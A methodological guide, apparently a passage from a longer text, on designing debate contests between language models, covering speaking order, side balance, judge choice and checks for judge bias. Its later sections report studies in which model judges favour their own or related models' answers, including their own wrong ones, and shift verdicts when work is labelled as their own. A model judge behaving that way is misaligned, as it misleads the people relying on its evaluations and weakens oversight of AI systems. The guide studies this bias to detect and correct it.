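Liu and colleagues separated order from stance more cleanly. They selected 1,300 debates in which PRO and CON opened equally often and, according to the website's audience, each side won half the debates it opened and half the debates it closed. A judge that agreed with the audience would therefore have picked the last speaker half the time. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked PRO in 61% of the debates that PRO closed and 33% of those that CON closed. With four different sets of labels, it picked the last speaker in between 63% and 67% of debates. GPT-3.5 was judging finished transcripts of human debates, so the result can't show how well today's models use the chance to reply.

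Results from human judges are mixed. In a larger set of 6,058 debates from the same website, the side that spoke last won the audience vote 68% of the time. However, people presumably chose which debates to join, and someone who answers a challenge may pick one that looks easy to win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had people judge debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. They chose the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they favoured the first speaker in both cases. But there were only four stories, and the same side always opened in each. The opener accused the culprit in two stories and an innocent suspect in the other two. Openers might have won more often because they had the more convincing case in most of the stories, and running each story in both speaking orders would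 have tested this.

*When Order Matters* (2026) also reports an advantage for the first speaker, in discussions where several models took turns and the majority answer became the group's. A strong model had more influence when it spoke before two weaker ones than after them. Those models could change their answers, whereas debaters in a judged contest have to keep defending their side, and the judge decides only at the end. Because the results differ so much, experimenters should measure the order effect for their own judge and format instead of assuming that speaking last helps.

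### Random assignment or exact balance

Instead of running every version, the experimenter can toss a coin before each debate to decide which model argues PRO and which speaks first. Over a very large number of debates, the models will get the easier side and the last word about equally often, but in a small contest they may not.

Suppose 14 models play a round robin in which each pair debates three times. If a coin toss decides who speaks last, each pair has a 25% chance that one model will speak last all three times, so this will happen in about 23 of the 91 pairs. Each model debates 39 times and will usually speak last between 16 and 23 times, but some will do so more often. If speaking last raises the log-odds of winning by 1.0, a model of average skill that speaks last 24 times will win about 55% of its debates against equal opponents. Unpopular stances can distort win rates in the same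 way. If defending the side the judge dislikes lowers the log-odds by 1.0, the same model would win about 45% of its debates if it had to defend that side in 24 of them.

Chance matters less when all the debates are between the same two models. In 200 debates, a typical imbalance is for one model to speak last 107 times and the other 93 times. With the same order effect, this raises the favored model's win rate by less than two percentage points. The experimenter can also correct for the imbalance afterwards, as long as the records show which model argued each side and which spoke last.

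Random assignment also has an advantage: a budget of 200 debates can cover 200 questions once instead of 100 questions twice. A wider set is more representative, but when a model wins a debate on a question that appears only once, the experimenter can't see whether it would also have won from the other side. When sides are very unequal, as they were in the contests above, side-swapped pairs usually give a more precise comparison for the same number of debates. (The standard errors have to take the pairing into account.)

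The experimenter can balance sides and speaking order exactly and still assign questions at random. To do this, they can draw up a list in which each model argues each side and speaks last equally often, then shuffle the questions among the places on the list. If each pair of models has to debate in all four combinations of side and speaking order equally often, the number of debates per pair must be a multiple of four. Three debates can't be split equally even between two combinations.

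### Why balanced win rates drift towards 50%

Averaging over both speaking orders makes a contest fair, but it doesn't recover the win rate that skill alone would produce. Suppose A is better than B by 0.8 in log-odds. If neither model had any other advantage, A would win 69% of the time. Now suppose the last word is worth 2.0 and both sides are equally easy. The balanced win rate is the average of A's win rates when it speaks last and when it speaks first:

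$$W_A = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.8+2.0)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.8-2.0)}}\right] = \frac{94.3\% + 23.1\%}{2} \approx 59\%$$

The two changes are equal in log-odds but not in percentage points. Having the last word raises A's win rate from 69% to 94%, a gain of 25 points. Losing the last word lowers it to 23%, a loss of 46 points. The gain is smaller because A was already likely to win, so it had fewer defeats to reverse than victories to lose.

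| Advantage of the last word | A wins when speaking last | A wins when speaking first | Balanced win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 86% | 45% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 94% | 23% | 59% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 10% | 54% |

Unequal sides have the same effect. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the favoured stance had an advantage of perhaps 1.7 in log-odds. If every question favoured one side by that much, a balanced win rate of 60% would correspond to a skill gap of about 0.75 in log-odds, enough to win 68% of debates on questions where both sides are equally easy to argue.

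Under these assumptions, averaging never reverses the result, so the better model always stays above 50%. But the size of its lead depends on the contest as well as on the models. Two experimenters could test the same pair and report 65% and 54% simply because one judge favored the last speaker more strongly. Running more debates would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two figures together.

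A large skill gap can hide an order effect in the same way. This may help explain why the second speaker's advantage was less clear when o3 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, since o3 won 76% of those debates. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If having the last word won 69% of debates between equal models, the second speaker should still have won about 63% of these debates, well above what chance would produce.

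The experimenter can undo the compression by averaging log-odds instead of percentages. In the example, win rates of 94.3% and 23.1% correspond to log-odds of 2.8 and −1.2, which average 0.8, or 69% when converted back. Reedi and colleagues did something similar to decide each match. For each contestant, they added up the logarithms of the judge model's probabilities over all four versions, and they awarded the match to the contestant with the higher total. If the two probabilities in each version add up to one, this gives the same winner as adding the log-odds. However, the method relies on the judge's probabilities being meaningful, and one nearly certain verdict can outweigh the other three.

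Averaging log-odds fails when a model wins every debate of one version, because a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds. This can easily happen when there are only a few debates of each version. The average also assumes that the side effect is the same on every question. If PRO is much easier on some questions and much harder on others, the win rate within even a single version will be closer to 50% than skill alone would make it. In that case the experimenter needs a statistical model with a separate side effect for each question.

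The 69% is how often A would win if neither model had an advantage from its side or speaking order, and the 59% is how often it wins across the debates as run. Reports that give only the second kind of figure should at least include the win rates for each side and speaking order, so readers can see how lopsided the debates were.

### When one model is better at speaking second

Speaking last may help one model more than the other, although we have assumed so far that it helps both equally. One model may be good at finding flaws in an argument it has just read, while another is better at building a case from scratch. The win rate averaged over both speaking orders then measures a mixture of the two abilities, and the models' debates against each other don't show which ability gave the winner its advantage.

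Suppose A wins 80% of its debates against B when it speaks last and 40% when it speaks first. More than one explanation fits these results exactly. A could be better by about 0.5 in log-odds in either position, with speaking last adding about 0.9 for both models. Or the models could be equally good at speaking first, with speaking last adding about 1.4 for A and only 0.4 for B.

Having each model debate itself can distinguish between these two explanations. If the last word helps both models equally, the second speaker should win about 71% of the time in both A's and B's debates against themselves. If A is better only when speaking last, the second speaker should win about 80% of A's debates against itself and 60% of B's. For 100 questions, this check needs 200 extra debates, one per model on each question, with PRO opening half of them.

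Someone choosing a model to help answer an opponent's brief should care most about how well it debates when speaking second, while someone drafting an opening statement needs the model that does better when speaking first.

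## Choosing judges and checking their verdicts

Different judges can pick different winners, even in a perfectly balanced contest. The judges can be experts, ordinary readers, one language model or several. The choice affects the contest's cost, the noise in its results and what a win means.

### Experts, lay readers and models

Expert judges can be specialists in the subject or adjudicators from competitive debating. A specialist may recognise a false claim that the opposing debater missed, so a win suggests that the case survives informed scrutiny. An adjudicator applies the conventions of competitive debating, such as penalising a speaker who leaves a point unanswered. Both kinds of judge are scarce and expensive, and on a panel of two or three, one person's taste can change the result.

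Lay judges show which case persuades ordinary readers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, participants received $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus $0.50 if they named the true culprit. The researchers discarded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. At those rates, 1,000 usable verdicts would cost about $4,900 in base pay, before the recruitment platform's fees. Lay readers also respond to style. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit common biases moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

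A model judge is far cheaper than a human judge. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, reading a 2,000-token transcript and writing a 500-token verdict would cost about 2.3 cents. But a win means only that this model ruled for that side, and running more debates won't remove a bias that affects every verdict.

When a panel of models judges a debate, some of their errors cancel out. If three judges each pick the better case 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, expanding panels from three model judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. It's probably better to add judges from different developers than more copies of one model.

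The same experiments suggest that judges should vote separately. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from several models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Among human judges, a simple majority vote was correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, and discussion did not raise accuracy further.

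| Judge | What a win means | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | The case satisfied people who know the subject or the conventions of debating | Highest, depending on fees | Individual taste, because there are few judges |
| Lay people | Ordinary readers found the case more convincing | About $4,900 plus platform fees | Inattention and differences between readers |
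| One model | This model preferred the case | About $23 at the prices above | Biases that affect every verdict |
| Three models | At least two of these models preferred the case | About $70 if each charges the same | Biases that the models share |

Many experimenters will want models to judge every debate and people to judge a random sample. The sample shows whether the models' verdicts match the human verdicts that matter for the intended use.

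### What human raters add

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates, which are formal debates with one side for a motion and one against. Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model, faced 20 experienced human debaters over six turns. Five people rated each anonymised debate, naming a winner and scoring the debaters on 11 aspects of quality. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

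That percentage corresponds to exactly 256 of 500 individual verdicts. Verdicts from five people reading the same debate are likely to be correlated, because all five respond to the same speeches. If the correlation were 0.4, the 500 verdicts would be worth about 190 independent ones. Either way, the result is too close to 50% to show that the model was better or worse than its opponents. Since debates between two models are cheap to produce, an experimenter who can afford 500 human verdicts will usually get a more precise win rate from 500 debates with one rater each than from 100 debates with five. A smaller set of debates still needs several raters each to measure how much people disagree.

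The quality scores help explain the wins. Llama generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. This difference would not show up if judges recorded only the winners.

Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own stance before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued for it. The stronger case may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their stance to match the verdict they had just given. An experimenter could test this by asking half the raters for their new stance before the verdict and half after it. Until then, a change of stance isn't independent confirmation that the verdict was right.

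### How closely model judges match people

The most detailed comparison of model judges with people uses single speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to rate 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The speeches averaged about 600 words and came from expert human debaters, programs that combined arguments written by people, and older computer systems. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side.

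The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both judges kept their usual mix of ratings but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Sternlicht and colleagues used a weighted version, which treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. They took pairs of human raters who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a model and recalculated kappa.

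Several models agreed with a person about as well as another person did, and Qwen-2.5-72B did slightly better. Human agreement is a low standard here, since kappa was roughly 0.4 or lower for both people and models. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Above that size, neither size nor reputation reliably predicted agreement with people. OpenAI's o3 underperformed, and two small Qwen models agreed with people more than GPT-4o did. An experimenter should therefore test a judge on debates before choosing it.

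Agreement was much higher on the average quality of speeches from each source. For five strong judges, average scores correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.92. Among the Qwen models, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.13 for the three smallest, 0.70 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at least 0.86 for larger ones. But the sources ranged from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to expert debaters. Two current frontier models are much closer in quality, so these correlations don't show that a judge can tell which of them argued better.

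Model judges also exaggerated the differences between speakers. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches an average of about 4, much as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A contest that adds up model judges' scores or margins could therefore show a larger gap than one judged by people.

Five strong judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, but Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches to check this against. Some of GPT-4.1's lead may reflect presentation, because it wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings. In the study by Belluzzo and colleagues, human raters judged a different model only about level with experienced debaters.

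These results don't show how well the models judge an exchange of rebuttals, since Sternlicht and colleagues used only opening speeches. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score may help, as it slightly improved most of the larger judges, although it made some small ones worse.

### The judge's opinion before the debate

If a judge favours one stance before the debate starts, the debaters can do little to change its verdict. Such a bias may explain why the judge used by Carro and colleagues chose the same stance in about 84% to 86% of its verdicts on a question. Coin tosses would have given the more popular stance only about 58% of the 24 verdicts on each question in simultaneous debates, and 61% of the 12 in sequential debates.

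But Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's opinion beforehand, and one stance may simply have had better arguments available. Agreement was lower, at 78%, when a single model argued for one stance and the judge questioned it. However, a coin toss would give a higher figure in that case, about 64%, because each question had only eight verdicts.

The remedy is to ask the judge for a verdict before it reads the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, then did both again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Those who began with less confidence seemed to gain more, but the difference could be due to chance.

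Debate barely changed the accuracy of some model judges. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic in its system prompt, then asked about a specific claim. With a true belief, it was correct 91% of the time before the debate and 93% afterwards. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs in the same way, improved from 4% to 20%. A belief written into a prompt may be more rigid than one a model already holds, but the difference between the two judges suggests that some models are easier to persuade.

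The experimenter can ask a model judge the question alone ten times, listing the answers in each order five times. Each attempt should be a separate conversation, because a judge that can see its earlier answer may try to be consistent with it. If the settings make the model repeat itself word for word, asking the question in a few different wordings gives a better measure of its opinion. People can't forget an answer they have just given, so it may be worth asking a separate group from the same population for its opinions.

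Knowing the judge's prior opinion makes the results more informative. Suppose A and B debate 100 questions from both sides, and the judge leans one way on every question. The figures are invented:

| Debater | Wins when the judge already agreed | Wins when the judge disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 108 of 200 |
| B | 80 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 92 of 200 |

A's balanced win rate is only 54%, because the judge kept its original opinion in 168 of the 200 debates. In the other 32, A changed the judge's mind 20 times and B 12 times. Publishing these counts shows readers how few verdicts the debaters changed. Reporting only those 32 debates would be wrong, because keeping a judge who already agrees is also part of debating.

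### Preference for longer speeches

The GPT-4-Turbo judge that Khan and colleagues used favoured longer arguments even when shorter ones were more truthful, so at first they couldn't tell whether a new prompt had improved a debater or just made it write more. Newer judges often have the same preference, but its strength varies widely.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators in several languages. When people saw a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured length much more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured it slightly less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that an answer twice as long as another to the same medical question ranked 1.3 places higher on average. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so this association alone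 doesn't prove a bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that separates the two explanations. The judge compares a response with a copy padded with filler, then compares a complete response with one cut short. A judge that responds to quality should prefer the complete response to the shortened one, but should not prefer the padded copy to the original. Three of the judges favoured padding, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded response, at −0.12, and still chose the complete response 96% of the time. An experimenter can run this test on 20 or 30 speeches from trial debates before choosing a judge.

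Argument length can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), most model judges were least likely to make confident mistakes when arguments were 90 to 120 words long. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B became more likely to make them, but Phi-4 14B did not. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the accuracy of four stronger judges generally fell with length on three of its six datasets. No single word limit will suit every judge, so it is worth running trial debates at two or three lengths. If model A wins at 100 words and model B wins at 300, the report should give both results.

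### Judges too weak to follow the argument

Some judges can't check the claims they weigh. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied such judges using coding and logic problems whose solutions a program could mark. One model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, another judge read only the proposer's defence of its solution.

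The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 0.14 to 0.16 for three pairs of models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge. It made no clear difference for two other pairs, in which the judges were gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critics in these pairs were also no better than the judges at recognising a wrong solution, so they could give the judges little help.

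Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described a capability floor, a level below which a judge gains nothing from debate. The critic helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. Qwen3-4B gained nothing in either code or maths, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it did check a claim. On the maths problems, it scored 0.625 when it was given only the proposed solution and 0.575 after a full debate.

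A judge above the floor may still trust the critic too much. Qwen3.5-35B recognised 88% of the cases where the critic was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong. Critics probably err more often on hard problems, which would explain some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said. In a contest between developers' models, a judge like this would reward the debater that sounds most like a reliable critic.

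It is uncertain where the floor lies. The study tested few pairs of models, the stronger judges differed from the weaker ones in many ways, and the critic was free to agree, unlike a debater with an assigned side. Cao and Zhao concluded that weaker judges could still tell stronger debaters apart. Both findings could be true, because noticing which debater is generally stronger may take less skill than checking a proof.

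In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge did about as well when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening response as when it also saw the rebuttals. An experimenter can check for the same pattern by having the judge decide a sample of debates from the opening speeches alone. If the judge nearly always picks the same winner as it did from the full debates, the contest mostly measures the quality of the opening speeches.

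### Checking a judge before and during the contest

The simplest check is to submit the same transcript to the judge several times. If two readings of a transcript produce the same winner 90% of the time, each reading matches the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time, assuming all the debates are equally close. Taking the majority of several readings reduces this random variation but not bias. A judge set to give identical answers every time will pass this check whatever its faults.

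For simultaneous debates, the experimenter should also have each debate judged twice, swapping which debater is presented first. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* compared two responses for overall quality, they gave the same verdict in both orders about 70% of the time. In 16% of comparisons they chose whichever response came first both times, and in 5% they chose whichever came second. An experimenter can count a verdict that changes with the order as half a win for each debater and report how often this happened.

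Planted debates show whether a judge notices serious faults. The experimenter takes real transcripts and damages one side, for instance by inserting an invented quotation, removing the answer to a central objection or making the debater concede its position. GPT-4.1's accidental concession about the round Earth would be a good fault to plant, since six model judges missed it. The damaged side should be the longer one in half of the planted debates, and each model's side should be damaged equally often. A judge that guesses has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 right, but a suitable judge should get nearly all of them right because the faults are so obvious.

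Public debate collections can also help check judges. *DebateBench* (2025) contains 32 debates in the British Parliamentary format, with scores and rankings from human adjudicators. In *DebateFlow*, by shippy, models name the winner of four-turn debates and score both sides. Because these transcripts are public, a judge model may have been trained on them, so they can't replace a fresh sample judged by people.

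Agreement between judges is easy to misread if one side usually wins. Suppose two judges each favour PRO in 85% of debates. They would agree 74.5% of the time even if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated. If they agree 80% of the time, kappa is only about 0.22, because their shared leaning toward PRO would produce most of that agreement by chance. Reporting kappa next to the raw percentage helps, as does calculating agreement between people on the same debates, because a model can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

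In June 2026, the LLM Debate Benchmark, a public contest between models, reported that pairs of its judges agreed 58% of the time when ties counted as verdicts and 85% of the time on clear winners. The margins of victory they gave had a correlation of 0.43.

The first two figures are compatible because in most disagreements one judge called a tie and the other named a winner. If the 85% covers all debates in which both judges named a winner, those debates make up at most 68% of the total, since a larger share would push overall agreement above 58%. The judges therefore named opposite winners in at most about 10% of debates, and in at least about 32% only one of them named a winner. A ranking based on these verdicts could change noticeably depending on how it treats ties.

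Two judges that each pick the better debater 92% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on about 85% of debates. But judges that share a bias toward long or confident speeches could agree just as often while being less accurate. Telling these cases apart requires human verdicts or planted debates, where the better debater is known in advance.

The correlation of 0.43 means that one judge's margins account for only about 18% of the variation in another's. One judge may score a debate as a narrow win and another as a wide one, so a single judge's margin is weak evidence of how much better a debater was. Averaging several judges' margins gives a more reliable measure. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, the average margins of two separate three-judge panels would have a correlation of about 0.69. When a contest has only one judge, counting wins is safer than adding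 up margins.

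## Testing whether a judge favours a model for its identity

A judge that passes all of these checks can still favour one of the debaters. Suppose a Claude model judges debates between Claude and Gemini and picks Claude more often than other judges do. It may prefer its own family's style or react to the name "Claude". It may also share that family's knowledge and errors, and so accept the Claude debater's claims more readily. If the judge and the Claude debater learned the same wrong date for a treaty, the judge will accept that date and may doubt an opponent who gives the correct one.

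All three effects raise Claude's win rate, but hiding the names removes only the judge's reaction to them. The experimenter also has to delete any names from the speeches. Even then, the style partly identifies the author. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system to identify which model wrote a text. It was right 74% of the time, even when the subject and the model version differed from those in its training examples. A judge without such training may be less accurate, but it can still prefer a text without identifying its author.

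### Evidence of self-preference

Much of the research builds on an experiment with news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person, without telling them who wrote either. If two models agreed about quality, their preferences for their own summaries over each other's would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4's preference for its own summaries over GPT-3.5's were 60%, GPT-3.5's preference for its own would be 40%. The total was higher for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured itself.

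GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the models' self-preference rose along with their accuracy. They take this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition contributes to self-preference.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But judges also chose their own wrong answers over correct ones, and stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

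Even that doesn't prove bias, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of beating a correct one and other models' wrong answers about 29%, so only about 6 points could be self-preference. Across the four earlier studies they reproduced, judges' uncertainty about the right answer accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, for example in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points on open-ended questions.

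Those are mostly small or old models, but newer ones show self-preference too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked that answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

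Claude Opus 5 gained only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could hardly have gained more. Its self-preference may therefore be stronger than the figure suggests. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it is also possible that some judges were right to rank their own answers higher than the others did.

Familiar wording probably explains part of the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, and no judge assessed its own text. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the association between family and verdict by 61%. Predictable text might also be better, so this doesn't establish that familiarity caused the preference.

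Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeating the task 30 times. The models then scored all the selections without being told which model had made them. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, but the researchers found no overall self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

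*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes were more like their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. A frontier judge might therefore find another frontier model unusually convincing even if a different developer built it.

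Debates also provide some evidence. A 2024 replication of work by Kenton and colleagues turned grade-school maths problems into two-choice questions by generating 100 wrong answers with proofs. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta debated each other in a single-turn round robin, and four judges each produced a ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. The GPT judges may have been too harsh on Llama 2 7B, or the Llama judges may have been too lenient or worse at spotting mistakes in maths. The rankings don't show which explanation is right, because no judge came from a third developer.

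### The judge-by-debater table

To look for favouritism, the experimenter can have judges from different families read the same debates, then compare how often each debater wins. Suppose models A and B debate 400 times with sides and speaking order balanced. The figures are invented:

| Judges | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 62% | 38% |
| From B's family | 50% | 50% |
| From other developers | 55% | 45% |

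It is better to read down a column than across a row, because the debater stays the same and only the judge changes. Reading across the rows is misleading. The A-family judges look heavily biased because they give A 24 points more than B, and the B-family judges look fair, but A may deserve its 62%, in which case the B-family judges are the biased ones.

The choice of comparison can make a large difference. When Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each judge gave to its own family and to others, Qwen seemed to favour itself by 16 points and Yi, a weaker family, by almost nothing. That comparison mostly measured how good each family's answers were. They also compared how much support different judges gave to the same family's answers. Qwen received 62.0% from its own judge and 54.4% from the others, and Yi received 49.7% and 42.1%, a gap of 7.6 points in each case. The gaps for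 all four families were between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

These gaps may understate the effect, because judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted those reversals as ties. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for the verdicts of two human annotators on items where the annotators agreed.

In the invented example, let $q$ be A's win rate with an unbiased judge, $f_A$ the number of points that A-family judges add to it, and $f_B$ the number that B-family judges take away:

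$$62 = q + f_A, \qquad 50 = q - f_B$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $f_A + f_B = 12$. At least one family's judges therefore show favouritism, but we can't tell which from these judges alone. If A deserves 50%, all of the favouritism comes from A's family, and if A deserves 62%, all of it comes from B's.

Outside judges give an estimate of $q$, the win rate A deserves. If their 55% is unbiased, A-family judges add 7 points to A's win rate and B-family judges subtract 5. But outside judges can be biased too. If they favour A by 3 points, A deserves only 52%, so A-family judges add 10 points and B-family judges subtract 2.

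People can check the outside judges without reading all 400 debates, by reading only those on which a judge from one debater's family disagrees with a judge from the other's. Suppose these two judges disagree on 60 debates, each picking its own family's debater in 54 and the rival's in 6. They agree on the other 340, of which A wins 194. If people read the 60 disputed debates and choose A in 26, A's total is 220 out of 400, or 55%.

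An answer key can suggest which judge showed more favouritism. If A defended the correct answer in only 18 of the 54 debates, the A-family judge was wrong in 36 and the B-family judge in 18, so more of the favouritism probably came from the A-family judge. This is only a guide, since the debater with the correct answer sometimes argues worse.

*PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated control judges. The result was positive for most of the judges and related models tested. Subtracting the controls isolates family preference, but it also hides any preference that all the model judges share. That shared preference still distorts win rates, so the figure before subtraction is worth publishing too.

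Favouritism of this size is more likely to change the result when the debaters are close in strength. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, judges were slightly more lenient towards their own families, but correcting for this didn't change the order of the models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the judges' self-preference. GPT and Claude judges in that study favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges didn't, so one judge's measured bias may be a poor guide to another's.

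### The label test

An experimenter can test whether a judge reacts to names by showing it the same transcripts with the true names, with the names swapped, and with no names, each time in a separate conversation.

Suppose A wins 55% of 200 debates without names, 59% with true names and 51% with the names exchanged. Exchanging the names changed a net 16 verdicts, or 8 points. Half of that, 4 points, is what A gains from the true names compared with no names. If A had won 59% with both true and exchanged names, the particular names would have had no net effect, but showing names at all would have changed how the judge read the debates. At the earlier price of 2.3 cents per verdict, the 600 verdicts would cost about $14, less than most other checks.

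Panickssery and colleagues ran an early version of this test with summaries. On one of their two sets of news articles, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reverse their preferences and favour the summary wrongly labelled as their own. They found no clear effect on the other set, or with Llama 2 as judge.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) found much larger shifts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post on ten titles, then voted for the best post under each title without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time when they were unlabelled, 60% when they were labelled Claude and 18% when they were labelled Gemini. Gemini's share of votes for its own posts fell from 45% without labels to 11% with true ones. A name can therefore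 lower a model's share of votes even when the judge belongs to the same family. The study used only 30 posts, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain, but the largest are hard to dismiss.

A judge that sees real product names may favour one because of its reputation or because it recognises the name as its own. To separate these effects, Chae and colleagues ran a second experiment without product names. They labelled each selection of story elements as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own, and their actual source made almost no difference.

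All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for work labelled as someone else's. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

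In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showing true product names had much less effect than the words "your own". On the same 200 questions, judges placed their own answers 1.24 places too high with names hidden and 1.15 places too high with names shown. A judge may not recognise its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The study didn't swap names between answers, so it can't show how much a famous name would help a weaker answer.

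Labels that say only whether a person or a model wrote a statement may have little effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), o3-mini's agreement with a statement rose by 0.67% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and by 0.6% when it was attributed to a language model, compared with no attribution. Some other judges agreed slightly less with statements attributed to a model.

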